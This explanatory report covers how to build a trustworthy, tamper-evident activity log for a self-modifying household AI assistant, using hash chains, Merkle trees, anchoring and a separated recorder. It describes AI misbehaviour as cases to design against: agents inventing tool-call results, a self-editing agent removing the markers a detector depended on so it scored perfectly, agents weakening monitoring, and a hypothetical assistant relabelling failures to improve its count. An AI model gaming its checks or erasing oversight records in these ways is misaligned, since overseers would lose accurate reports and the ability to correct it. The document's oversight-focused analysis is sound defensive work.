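|---|---|---|
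| The model declines | The model replies that it can't buy the game and proposes no tool call | The model's own text |
| A filter blocks | A separate classifier at the model company stops the response | The API's stop reason and category |
| A policy denies | The model proposes the purchase and a rule in the harness forbids it | The rule, its version and its verdict |
| Permission is missing | No rule forbids the purchase, but the assistant has no account with the shop | The missing tool or failed login |
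| A tool fails | The shop's server doesn't reply in time | The error code and the time waited |
| Silence | The child hears nothing | A request with no playback after it |

A model's own refusal is hard to log because it is ordinary text and would normally arrive with the same stop reason as a helpful answer. A person or another model has to read it and decide whether it was a refusal, and some cases are borderline, such as "I've found the game, but ask your mum first". The entry should therefore mark the label as a judgement and record who or what made it.

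A filter labels its interventions, but the label is easy to misread. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* defines the stop reason "refusal" as classifiers intervening over a possible policy violation while the response was streaming, but the company's list of stop reasons says the same code means Claude declined to respond. A log that keeps only the word "refusal" can't show whether the model or a classifier stopped the response. The code also arrives inside a successful response, so a program that counts errors will miss it.

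The API adds a policy category and a readable explanation. Anthropic's library for the Ruby programming language lists these two fields and a type, but no rule version, so the company could change its classifier without the family's log showing it. The harness can at best save the response's identifier, the model's name and the time, which might let the company look up the rest.

Anthropic advises developers to retry a refused request on a fallback model. If that model complies, the child gets an answer, and a log of final answers shows neither the refusal nor the harness's switch to another model. Both attempts therefore need log entries that point to the same request.

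An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructed developers to remove or update the refused turn before continuing the conversation. That may keep the conversation working, but a record later rebuilt from the conversation history would show no sign of the refusal, so the recorder has to capture the refusal when it happens.

In the same version, a blocked response could stop partway, after a word such as "Hello", with no refusal message unless the developer supplied one. On a screen the user would at least see the fragment. A voice assistant that waits for a full sentence before speaking would say nothing, and the child would probably assume it hadn't heard. Other causes of silence include a muted speaker and a crashed speech program. No component reports a missing reply, so the recorder needs a deadline. If no speech follows a request within, say, ten seconds, it writes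 an event for the missing reply.

Policy denials should be the easiest to explain, since a rule in code either applied or didn't. But the rule's name isn't enough if the assistant can edit its rules, because "Child purchases" might set a limit of €0 on Wednesday and €5 on Thursday. The harness should save the text of every version, and each event should include the version's hash and the values that triggered the rule, in this case the price and the speaker's guessed identity. When a rule escalates to a parent, the entry should name the parent as the decider if the parent said no, or the expired time limit if the parent didn't answer.

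A request can also fail several checks at once, although the first failure usually decides the outcome. In Kubernetes, the log should include the rule that determined the outcome, while listing the other rules is optional but can help an audit. The extra entries are worth having in a home. If the parents relax the purchase rule and the game still doesn't arrive, the log will already show that the missing shop account would also have blocked it.

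### Refusals per request

The number of refusals depends on how many requests the household makes as well as on how strict the assistant is. Suppose the panel shows 32 refusals for one day and 18 for a day in the school holidays. If people made 180 requests on the first day and 60 on the second, the refusal rate rose from 18% to 30% even though the count fell.

The number of requests also depends on what counts as one. Some of the 300 or so daily exchanges, such as a timer going off, contain no request to refuse. Including them would lower the first day's refusal rate from 18% to 11%. A child who is refused the same game five times adds five refusals or one, depending on the counting rule. Each component also needs its own denominator. The purchase check receives only the purchases the model proposes, so if the model starts declining them itself, the check will record fewer denials even though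 no child gets a game.

Monitoring systems often save space by keeping only a sample of routine traces. If the household kept all 32 refusals and one in ten of the 148 other requests, the log would contain 32 refusals and about 15 successes, and an unwary reader would calculate a refusal rate of 68%. The simplest safeguard is to log a short entry for every request, including successful ones, even if the recorder discards the wording.

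### Why a stated reason is not proof

If someone asks the assistant why it won't buy the game, it might say that it doesn't make purchases after six o'clock, even though the family has no such rule. The model generates this explanation from the text in its context, as it does any other sentence, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches what actually caused the refusal. The explanation may be correct, and it will often at least be plausible, which makes a wrong one harder to notice.

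The rest of the record has a related weakness. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. If the assistant edited its rules at 18:30 and refused the game at 18:42, the edit may have caused the refusal, but the times alone don't prove it.

How much to trust a reason depends on which component it came from. When the purchase check returns "deny" with its rule and version, the reason comes from the program that made the decision, and a programmer can read the rule and confirm that it gives that result. A filter's category identifies the policy involved, but outsiders can't inspect the classifier behind it. A model's explanation of its own behavior has neither a rule to check nor an identified policy behind it.

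A programmer can test for the real cause by replaying the request. Suppose working memory contained a note to ask a parent before buying games. The programmer could run the saved input 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the model declined 19 times with the note and twice without it, the note made a large difference, even if the model gave another reason. The test needs the exact input, the model's version and its settings. OpenTelemetry has fields for the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the seed, which makes repeated runs more alike. Tools should be disconnected during the replay because it could otherwise buy real games.

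### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and specialists disagree about whether this reasoning text should be logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action a model proposed but deliberately exclude the reasoning that led to it. Others want developers to log how an agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Google's approach to securing agents also includes logging intermediate reasoning, where feasible.

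The Flight Recorder's designers argue first that reasoning text isn't stable, because it varies between providers and versions. That is a good reason not to build searches or automatic checks on it, but a weaker reason not to store it, since the text behind Friday's order doesn't change once the model has produced it. The household keeps speech transcripts even though they also vary with the version of the speech recogniser, and it records the version with each one.

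Their concern about privacy is more serious in a home. The reasoning may repeat what somebody said and then add guesses, for example that a guest who asked for a pharmacy's opening hours is ill. Those guesses appear nowhere else and may be wrong. Their concern about intellectual property applies mainly to the model company. They also warn that providers' contracts may forbid logging the text, in which case the record has to leave it out. If a provider returns only a summary or a count of reasoning tokens, the record can include only that, and it should label any summary as a summary.

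The best argument for keeping the reasoning text, however, is that it can show plans the assistant rejected. Suppose the assistant considered paying for the groceries with a card it had found in an old email, then used the approved one. The eight fields would describe an ordinary order. The parents would learn only from the reasoning text that the assistant had access to the other card number. The METR findings mentioned earlier, about agents that shared techniques for faking tool calls, also depended on saved transcripts, although such passages are not necessarily private reasoning.

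The argument about retrieved information is less convincing. If a recipe page contained hidden instructions to add an item to the order, the model's reasoning might include them, which would be a useful lead. But the model might also follow the instructions without mentioning them. The context field is firmer evidence that the page was in the input, and replaying the request without the page would test whether it influenced the order. Reasoning text has the same limitation as any other stated reason, and its length and detail can make it seem more reliable than it is.

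Where the provider allows it, a reasonable compromise for this household is to keep the model's reasoning for purchases, unlocking and code changes as a separate payload with a short retention period. The payload should be labelled as text the model wrote, not as an established cause of the action. The other fields should be complete enough for an investigator to work without the reasoning.

### Finding an event again

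Structured fields take more effort to set up than lines of text, and they help mainly when somebody searches the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in three simulated incidents and searching for them under five versions of their recorder, the simplest of which wrote plain logs without the eight fields. They measured precision, the share of results that are correct, and recall, the share of correct events that the search finds.

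In the first incident, a malicious instruction in a document led an agent to take a destructive action. A search of the plain logs for "policy_eval" or "guardrail", meant to find the guardrail check on that action, returned 79 matches, of which one was right (a precision of 0.013). A search for "delegation", meant to show whether another agent had delegated the action, returned 13 matches, again with one right (a precision of 0.077). Structured fields made it possible to search for events where a specific rule had run, or to follow a pointer from the action to the event that requested it. With these fields, precision and recall were both 1.0 on all five questions about the incident. The plain logs scored zero on the question about the full chain of events because nothing in them linked one event to the next.

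The advantage was smaller in the second incident, when an agent acted on the wrong environment. A text search for "staging" returned two events, one of which was correct. In the third incident, a dispute between two organisations, every version of the log contained enough to establish what had happened, but only the version with outside anchoring let a neutral party check the record without trusting either side.

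These results support structured fields, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers invented the incidents, planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they ran the search test only once. They acknowledge that plain logs are a weak baseline compared with a mature audit system, and that part of the improvement comes from the search software. The comparison also favoured the structured search because it used the exact name of the guardrail rule, "destructive_command_check", while the text search used general words. A text search for the same name might have done much better than 1 in 79.

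They ran their recorder on five real traces from SWE-agent, but only to measure its speed and storage. Those traces contained 38 events, all of them shell commands or file reads and edits. None was an approval or a delegation, so the evidence for the delegation lookup, one of the two main results, comes entirely from simulated data.

The link between events is probably the most useful part for the household. A parent who wants to know why the shop charged €66.80 can start at order 4471, follow one pointer to the approval and another to the meal planner's request, and read only three entries. Searching a year's 730,000 events for "order" would also return unrelated entries, such as those where the children ordered the assistant to play a song.

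## How hash chains and outside copies reveal edits

A parent who traces the €66.80 order back to its approval assumes nobody has changed the log entries since Friday. Engineers usually combine several methods to detect such changes, because each can miss some that another would reveal.

### A chain of four entries

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into a fingerprint of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the recorder computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

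h_i = H(h_{i−1} || x_i)

Here x_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The table shows a chain for one evening, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:24 Shop charged €66.80 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 18:42 Refused to buy a game | 3fa1 | b72c |
| 3 | 21:14 Unlocked the front door | b72c | 08de |
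| 4 | 21:20 Locked the front door | 08de | c95b |

Suppose somebody changes entry 3 to "21:14 Left the front door locked". A checking program recomputes the entry's fingerprint and gets 5e70, but entry 4 still holds the old one, 08de, so the check fails. If the person also puts 5e70 into entry 4, the fingerprint of entry 4 changes too, and the mismatch moves to entry 5. Deleting entry 3, or swapping it with entry 2, also breaks a link. The check can't detect a change to the newest entry, because no later entry holds its fingerprint yet.

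The same event must always produce the same bytes, or harmless changes will look like tampering. A program that loads a price of 66.80 and saves it as 66.8 changes the fingerprint without changing the price. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by storing events in a strict form of CBOR, a compact data format, with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

### Rebuilding the whole chain

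An editor who controls the entire file can change entry 3 and then recompute every fingerprint after it, leaving a valid chain with a false history. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this weakness in an open-source package that keeps hash-chained logs for AI agents. An operator could delete a day of embarrassing entries and recompute the chain, and the file would still pass its own check. At the Flight Recorder's speed of about 48 millionths of a second per event, rebuilding a year of the household's log (730,000 entries) would take 35 seconds.

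To catch this, the checker needs something that the editor can't reach, such as an outside copy of the newest fingerprint. Halo-record's design calls for a witness, a party beyond the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The nightly message to the grandmother already contains the fingerprint, but it should also give the number of entries so that a checker knows which entry the fingerprint belongs to after the record has grown.

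Her messages may not convince a stranger, however. Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers, and a relative's messages might not convince the grocery shop either. This argument is sound, though Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, has a commercial interest in it because he intends to fund the package with a hosted witness service.

### Keys that the recorder destroys

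The other option is to use a secret key. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a fingerprint computed from both the data and the key, so someone who changes an entry without the key can't compute a valid MAC for it. But the recorder needs the key to write entries. If the key is stored on the recorder's computer, an intruder who takes over that computer also gets the key.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by giving every entry a different key and destroying each key after use. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere first agree on a starting key. For entry j, with key A_j, the recorder then does the following:

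1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives the chain fingerprint Y_j.
2. It computes Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j) and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j).
4. It erases A_j.

If an intruder takes over the computer after entry 4, the only key left there is A_5. Rewriting entry 3 requires A_3, and computing A_3 from A_5 would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody can do in practice. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check every entry. Cryptographers call a scheme like this forward-secure, because stealing the current key doesn't help anyone forge earlier entries. Bellare and Yee (2003), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, defined forward security formally and gave constructions that they proved secure. Their main building block is a generator that produces a sequence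 of random-looking keys, and they applied it to access logs on machines that an intruder might break into.

The intruder can still delete entries. If entries 3 and 4 are gone, the remaining two still have valid codes, and the only sign of the deletion is the log's abrupt end. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the recorder therefore finishes each log file with a closing entry and then destroys the last key. The intruder can't write a valid closing entry after entry 2, because that would also require A_3. The trusted machine will detect the missing closing entry when the computer next contacts it. In a home, a power cut could also leave a file unfinished, so some of these alarms would be false.

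The scheme depends on erasing the old key in step 4. If an intruder gets in between steps 2 and 4, the current entry is unprotected. Old keys might also survive on a flash drive, since these drives often write new data to a different place and leave the old data intact for a while. The recorder should keep the current key in ordinary memory where it can, although it then needs a safe way to restart after a power cut.

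Anyone who has the starting key can forge the whole record. If both parents had a copy, either could rewrite the record and blame the other. Schneier and Kelsey reduce this risk by having a less trusted reader, such as a repair technician, send the latest chain fingerprint and its authentication code to the trusted machine. The machine checks that they match and may then supply keys for reading particular entries, but never a key for altering them.

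If the connection is fast and reliable, Schneier and Kelsey would send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. This suits a house with broadband, where the changing keys mainly protect entries written during an outage. They also suggest that separate machines record each other's latest chain fingerprints. If the grandmother had an assistant of her own, the two households could do this every hour. Someone who wanted to rewrite Tuesday's entries in one house would then also have to alter the record in the other.

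### Proving one entry without the rest

Suppose the shop denies charging €66.80 and the family wants to show that the entry was in its record on Friday. With a hash chain, the shop would need every link from that entry to the fingerprint the witness holds. If the witness holds only one fingerprint for the year, the average entry is 365,000 links away, or 11.7 MB of hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving a log of 80 million events contains a particular event could take an 800 MB trace with a hash chain, while its own prototype needed about 3 KB.

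The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For the four entries above, the recorder hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d to get cd, and ab and cd to get a single root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the family supplies its text and an inclusion proof, which here is the two hashes d and ab. The shop hashes the text to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, and hashes ab with cd. If the result equals the root that the witness holds, entry 3 was in the record when the recorder computed that root.

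Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The household's 730,000 entries are more than 2^19 (524,288) but fewer than 2^20 (1,048,576), so a proof for any of them needs at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is at most 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that it can also prove that a list of search results is complete. Each branch stores a summary of the entries beneath it, such as the largest purchase, and the hashes cover that summary. If the mother asks for every purchase above €50, the program can skip a branch whose largest purchase was €30, and her phone can verify that the skip was justified. The program can't leave a €92 purchase in the record out of the results unless the recorder entered the wrong amount, such as €9.20.

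### Proving that the record only grew

The root changes whenever the recorder adds an entry, so the grandmother receives a different root each night. She needs to know that Wednesday's record still contains everything from Tuesday's, but each inclusion proof covers only one entry.

A single consistency proof can show that all the earlier entries in a log are unchanged. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines such a proof for Google's system of public logs, which list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In its example, a tree grows from three entries to seven. The log supplies four hashes: one covering entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, and one covering entries 5 to 7. The checker combines the hash for entries 1 and 2 with the hash for entry 3, which should give the old root, and then uses all four hashes to compute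 the new root. If both roots match, the first three entries are the same in both trees.

A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For the household's log, that means at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. A phone that requested one proof every night would receive less than 250 kB in a year, and the proofs wouldn't reveal what anyone had said.

Someone has to carry out these checks. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log's operator who knows nobody will ever check a given root can tamper freely with the entries under it. If the grandmother saves the messages but never compares them, the family will learn of an edit only when a dispute leads someone to check. A small program on her phone could run the check automatically. Even checks on randomly chosen nights would help, since they would probably catch someone who tampered regularly.

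The computer in the cupboard could also keep two records, sending the grandmother roots from a true one while showing the parents a panel built from a false one. Both records would pass every internal check. Crosby and Wallach propose that the checkers compare the roots they have received, or that the operator publish each root in one place where everybody sees the same thing. The parents' phones should therefore compare their root with the grandmother's from time to time.

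### Two lists with one root

A tree made from pairs needs a rule for an odd number of entries. Bitcoin pairs the last hash with a copy of itself. Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, announced a flaw in this rule. The lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root because the program adds a copy of c to the first list.

If the third entry in a household record is "Shop charged €66.80", somebody could present a version in which the charge appears twice, and it would match the root that the witness saved. Lists with an even number of entries can have the same problem. Voight shows that [a, b, c, d, e, f] has the same root as [a, b, c, d, e, f, e, f], because the six hashes combine into three and the program then copies the third.

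In Bitcoin, an attacker could repeat transactions in a valid block without changing its fingerprint, then send the altered block to another computer. The computer would reject it, record the fingerprint as invalid, and then reject the genuine block too. Bitcoin's developers fixed this by rejecting repeated transactions before the program stores the block. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, no attack is known to have used the flaw, but one variant returned in a 2016 release and developers found another in 2023. Rewriting code can easily reintroduce a flaw when a rule needs a separate check to be safe, and a self-modifying assistant rewrites code often.

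Certificate Transparency's tree makes no copies. For n entries, it finds k, the largest power of two smaller than n, and builds one subtree from the first k entries and another from the rest:

Root(n entries) = H(1 || Root(first k) || Root(remaining n − k))

With three entries, k is 2, so the right side is the hash of c. With the list [a, b, c, c], k is also 2, but the right side is a hash of two copies of c, so the two roots differ. The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape.

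The 1 in the formula keeps a pair of hashes from being mistaken for a log entry. Certificate Transparency puts a 0 byte in front of every entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of every pair of hashes. Bitcoin's original tree has no such markers. Bitcoin Optech explains that a 64-byte transaction can therefore be mistaken for a pair of 32-byte hashes, which allows an expensive but feasible attack on lightweight programs that don't check whole blocks.

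The Flight Recorder also copies the last leaf when the number of events is not a power of two, as in its standard batch of 100. The danger is smaller than it was in Bitcoin because every event carries a sequence number and its predecessor's hash, so anyone who reads the batch in order should notice a repeated event. A household that builds its own recorder would still do better to use Certificate Transparency's rule and save the number of entries with each root.

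### How the Flight Recorder combines the layers

An anchor is a fingerprint of the record that an outside party keeps. The grandmother's text messages are anchors, and the Flight Recorder automates the same idea. It links events in a hash chain and groups them into batches called epochs, normally of 100 events. For each epoch t, it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and then computes

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

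The first epoch has no previous value, so it uses 32 zero bytes instead. Each R_t depends on all the epochs before it, so if somebody deletes Tuesday's epochs, Wednesday's first value will no longer match. The recorder keeps all event content in the house and publishes only R_t and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and nobody can easily rewrite.

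To check one event, the verifier uses the inclusion proof to compute M_t, combines it with R_{t−1} to get R_t, and compares the result with the published value. The verifier should also follow the published pointers back to make sure no epoch is missing. With 100 events in an epoch, the proof needs seven hashes, and R_{t−1} brings the total to 256 bytes. That is less than the 640 bytes for a single tree covering the whole year, but the family has to publish 7,300 values a year instead of one.

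Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, including the last two. They also created forks, in which a second recorder continues the same history differently. The table shows how often the verifier detected the tampering.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
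|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier never raised a false alarm. The chain revealed every edit and deletion except those affecting the final event, which has no successor. The Merkle tree revealed those too, because the recorder had already saved the event's hash when it closed the epoch. The verifier didn't detect a fork until it compared the log with an anchor, since each branch is valid by itself.

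These percentages show what the design can do in principle more than how it would perform against a skilled attacker. The test ran once, and its result follows almost directly from the mathematics. The results in the Merkle column also depend on the tamperer leaving the saved hashes alone, although someone who controls the whole computer could rebuild the tree along with the chain. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 epochs, so the final event was always in a closed epoch. In a working household, up to 99 of the newest events would be in an open one, which has no Merkle root or anchor yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the removal of the newest events after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

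### What it would cost the household

The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. Roughly one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch, which required the recorder to build the tree and sign a transaction for the blockchain. Over a year, the household's 730,000 events would need less than five minutes of computing and about 374 MB of storage, far less than the 14 GB of audio clips in the earlier example.

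Anchoring is the only part with a running fee. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the work that 100 anchors, covering 100,000 events, required on a test network, then estimated the fees. The estimate was $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper system that handles transactions in bulk and settles them on Ethereum. The household has 7.3 times as many events a year, so it would pay about $50,000 a year on Ethereum or about $16.80 on the layer-2 network.

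Epoch size also determines how long new entries stay unprotected. The researchers assumed one event per second, so a 100-event epoch would take under two minutes. The household produces 2,000 events a day, so the same epoch would take 72 minutes on average and much longer at night. An intruder at 3 a.m. might have hours to change recent entries. Anchoring at fixed intervals avoids this. The yearly costs below use the same estimated fee.

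| When the recorder anchors | Anchors a year | Cost a year on the layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 365 | $0.84 |
| Every 100 events | 7,300 | $16.75 |
| Every hour | 8,760 | $20.10 |
| Every ten minutes | 52,560 | $120.63 |

Anchoring every hour costs little more than anchoring every 100 events, and it limits the time an entry can go unanchored to one hour. It also makes a late anchor easy to spot. An operator could delay anchoring to rewrite recent entries first, so someone else has to watch for delays. These costs assume a certain fee level and an ether price of $2,500. If fees were ten times higher, hourly anchoring would cost about $200 a year.

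### Whom the family has to trust

Anchors can also be kept outside a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several alternatives by the trust each requires, though they tested only their own. The next table covers the main alternatives, along with write-once storage.

| Method | Whom the family must trust | Who can check a proof | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
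| Write-once storage | The device's maker and whoever keeps the device | Anyone with access to it | Who keeps it |
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its signing key | Anyone who accepts its certificate | Which authority to use |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, and at least one honest checker | Anyone with the proof | Which log to use |
| Public blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history | Anyone with the proof | Nothing about where to put the fingerprint |

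Schneier and Kelsey observe that hardware such as a write-once disc, or a paper printout, can prevent deletion, whereas cryptography can only detect it. But Crosby and Wallach point out that such devices are secure only if they work correctly. Someone with physical access could also replace the whole disc with a new one that holds a different history.

A timestamping authority signs a record's fingerprint together with the current time, without needing to see the record. The family has to trust it not to backdate a signature and to keep its signing key secret. A transparency log requires less trust in its operator because checkers can demand consistency proofs, but that works only if at least one honest checker compares what it received with what others received.

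The blockchain's advantage is that two parties can use it without having agreed on a trusted third party, which matters if the family ends up in a dispute with a company it had no dealings with before. Using a blockchain still requires some trust. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single computer to order transactions, and if it fails, new anchors arrive late, although earlier ones remain valid. The family must also announce in advance which blockchain account it uses. Otherwise, somebody could anchor a false history from another account and present it as the family's.

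None of these services needs to store the entries. If the computer in the cupboard burns and there is no other copy of the record, the anchors show that the record existed but can't restore it. The family therefore also needs a backup in another place.

A hash chain and an hourly message to the grandmother's phone are probably enough for disagreements within the family. For a dispute with the shop, a timestamping authority that both sides accept would be simpler than a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they say a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be the better choice when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. The blockchain is affordable at $20 a year, but this household would rarely need what it adds.

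### False entries and captured machines

All of these methods preserve whatever the recorder wrote, so the false "front door locked" entry from the night of the jammed bolt would still verify in ten years. The anchor doesn't confirm the time written in an entry either. Anchoring an entry at 22:00 proves that it existed by then, but a program could have written "21:14" at 21:55.

Entries written after an attacker takes over the computer are even less trustworthy because, as Schneier and Kelsey note, the attacker then controls what the machine writes. The attacker holds the current key and can produce valid codes for false entries, which the recorder will chain and anchor as usual. Anchoring more often protects more of the history from before the break-in, but it can't stop the attacker from adding false entries afterward.

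In practice, it is hard to find out when that moment was. Suppose the family discovers on Friday that an intruder has been in the system. Entries from Monday and Thursday all verify, and nothing in the chain shows when they stopped being reliable. If the intruder arrived on Wednesday, only Monday's entries are good evidence. The family has to get the date from somewhere else, such as the router's connection log. With a self-modifying assistant, one of its own changes to the recorder could have the same effect, so there may be no intruder to look for.

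## How self-modification can change the record, and where the recorder should run

An assistant can damage its record without changing any old entries. If it edits its own code on Thursday, the edit affects only what the recorder writes from then on, so every earlier fingerprint still matches and the grandmother's nightly check passes. In the earlier example, the assistant shortened some internal text to save money, and the log no longer gave reasons for refusals. A new retry routine might log only the last of three attempts to reach the shop, or a tidier error handler might record a jammed bolt under "warnings", which the panel doesn't display.

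### A perfect score without the markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that rewrites its own code. In each iteration, a control program picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The control program then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same.

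When the agent's input grew very long, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests of a database program had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log then became part of the agent's input. The agent later treated its code as tested.

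Zhang and colleagues had the system work on this fault. The harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran, and a detector searched the model's own text for the same markers. Only the harness should write them, so a marker in the model's text meant that the model was imitating a tool call.

The experiment ran for 150 iterations. The researchers tested each agent on three tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, because they expected a fault that appeared in one task to appear in others. A task earned up to one point for containing no imitated tool calls. A task with none could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. An agent's score was the average over its three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

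The second-best agent, node 96 in the archive, scored an average of 1.67, which two perfect tasks and one task with a single point would give. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to detect, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented result from the model's text. The researchers considered this a partial but genuine solution. A household would still want its record to keep the model's original text, because if the recorder received only the cleaned version, nobody could later tell that the model had invented anything.

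Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not fixed the fault. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector no longer worked.

The edit looked harmless. For each tool call, the old code wrote the tool's name, input and result as three marked items. The new code wrote them as one structured entry, under a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. A person reading the new log could still find every tool call, arguably in a more convenient form, because only the detector needed the markers.

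### Optimisation and intent

The search process is enough to explain this result, because it was more likely to build on agents with high scores, and an edit that disables the detector raises the score as well as one that fixes the fault. Zhang and colleagues connect the case to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A household assistant could come under the same pressure. Suppose the panel shows 12 failed tool calls a day, the parents ask the assistant to bring the number down, and it is allowed to edit the code that counts them. It could lower the number by repairing the connection to the shop or, more easily, by logging each timeout as "retried". If the assistant can change how the record counts something, the family shouldn't use that count to judge whether the assistant has improved.

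The experiment gives much less evidence about intent. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited its code, and its comment is consistent with ordinary tidying, but the agent did break an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues also found that this kind of behaviour was more frequent when the checking functions were visible, though they don't say how much more. This suggests that agents used what they could learn about the checks when choosing their edits. That could happen without any plan to deceive, since checks are easier to satisfy when the agent can see them. The case comes from one run with one model, so it can't show how common such edits are.

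Where to put the recorder doesn't depend much on the system's intent, because a careless edit and a deceptive one can leave the same gap in the record, and the same barrier would stop both. OpenAI disclosed cases in 2026 in which its agents altered records or weakened monitoring, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation for the two cases it announced in October.

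The researchers caught node 114 because the agents couldn't edit the control program, which chose agents and kept an archive of the code changes behind each one. Sakana AI credits this traceable history with exposing the edit quickly. For later systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

### A separate process, account and code base

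*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in advanced AI, sets the rule that the record of what an agent did must be written by the system that watched it, "never the agent itself". On the computer in the cupboard, putting the logging code in a separate file is not enough to meet this rule.

The recorder should run as its own process, separate from the assistant, so that if an edit crashes the assistant, the recorder keeps running and can log the crash. It also needs its own user account, because an operating system normally lets a program change any file that belongs to the account it runs under. If the two programs shared an account, the assistant could rewrite the recorder's file on disk, perhaps during a general clean-up, and the next restart would load the new version. The assistant's account must not have permission to change the recorder's program, settings or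 log files. The recorder's source code should also be kept outside the repository (the versioned folder of code) that the assistant may edit.

| Where the recorder runs | What an edit by the assistant could still affect | Extra work for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Everything about future entries, and often old ones | None |
| Separate process, same account | The recorder's program and files | A second program |
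| Separate process and account | Only the reports the assistant sends | Setting up and checking permissions |
| Separate computer | Only those reports, even if the assistant has administrator rights on its own computer | A second small computer and its updates |

Running the recorder under a second account is probably enough for this household, provided the assistant has no administrator rights. A parent who is tired of approving software installations could easily grant those rights, and the second account would then do little to protect the record. If the assistant needs administrator rights for its work, the recorder should run on another computer.

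This separation also makes it easier to tell whether an edit helped. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the read-only rules described earlier block shortcuts such as disabling the verifier, switching to another model or allowing the model more reasoning. Any improvement in the scores must then come from changes to the harness, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. A family needs the same assurance to know whether last week's edit made the assistant better.

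*L3M* (2026) describes an agent that can extend itself and whose log has a single writer, called the sequencer. Model calls and tools run outside the sequencer and can only report back to it. The sequencer stores the entry that authorises an action before the action starts, so the next pass can repair an interrupted one. But the sequencer belongs to the process that runs the agent, so a household that used this design would still need the second account.

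The same design would keep the assistant's working memory separate from the record. In *L3M*, the harness computes everything the model sees from the log, and some entries, such as token counts, never reach the model. An edit to the summarising code could remove information from the assistant's working memory, but not from the record.

### Putting the recorder in the path of each action

A recorder with its own account can still receive incomplete or false information. If the harness carries out an action and then reports it, an edit to the harness can drop or alter the report. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recorder for AI agents that is meant to capture what crossed the network and where it went, instead of what the agent's framework logs.

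Watching network traffic isn't quite enough, because most of it is encrypted. An observer could see that the assistant contacted the shop at 17:24 but not what it ordered. The recorder can read an order if it passes the order on itself. It then acts as a gateway, a program that every outside action has to go through. To unlock the front door, the household's system would work like this:

1. The assistant asks the gateway to unlock the door and names the spoken request that led to this.
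2. The gateway writes an entry with the proposed action and the assistant's current code version.
3. It checks the family's rules and records the verdict.
4. If the rules allow the action, it sends the command with a password that only the gateway holds.
5. It reads the sensor on the bolt and writes a second entry with the result.

As long as only the gateway holds the lock's password, an assistant that edits itself to skip the gateway cannot open the door. If the assistant had its own copy, it could edit itself to send commands straight to the lock, and those commands would not be recorded. The family should also keep the passwords for the shop and the language model only in the gateway.

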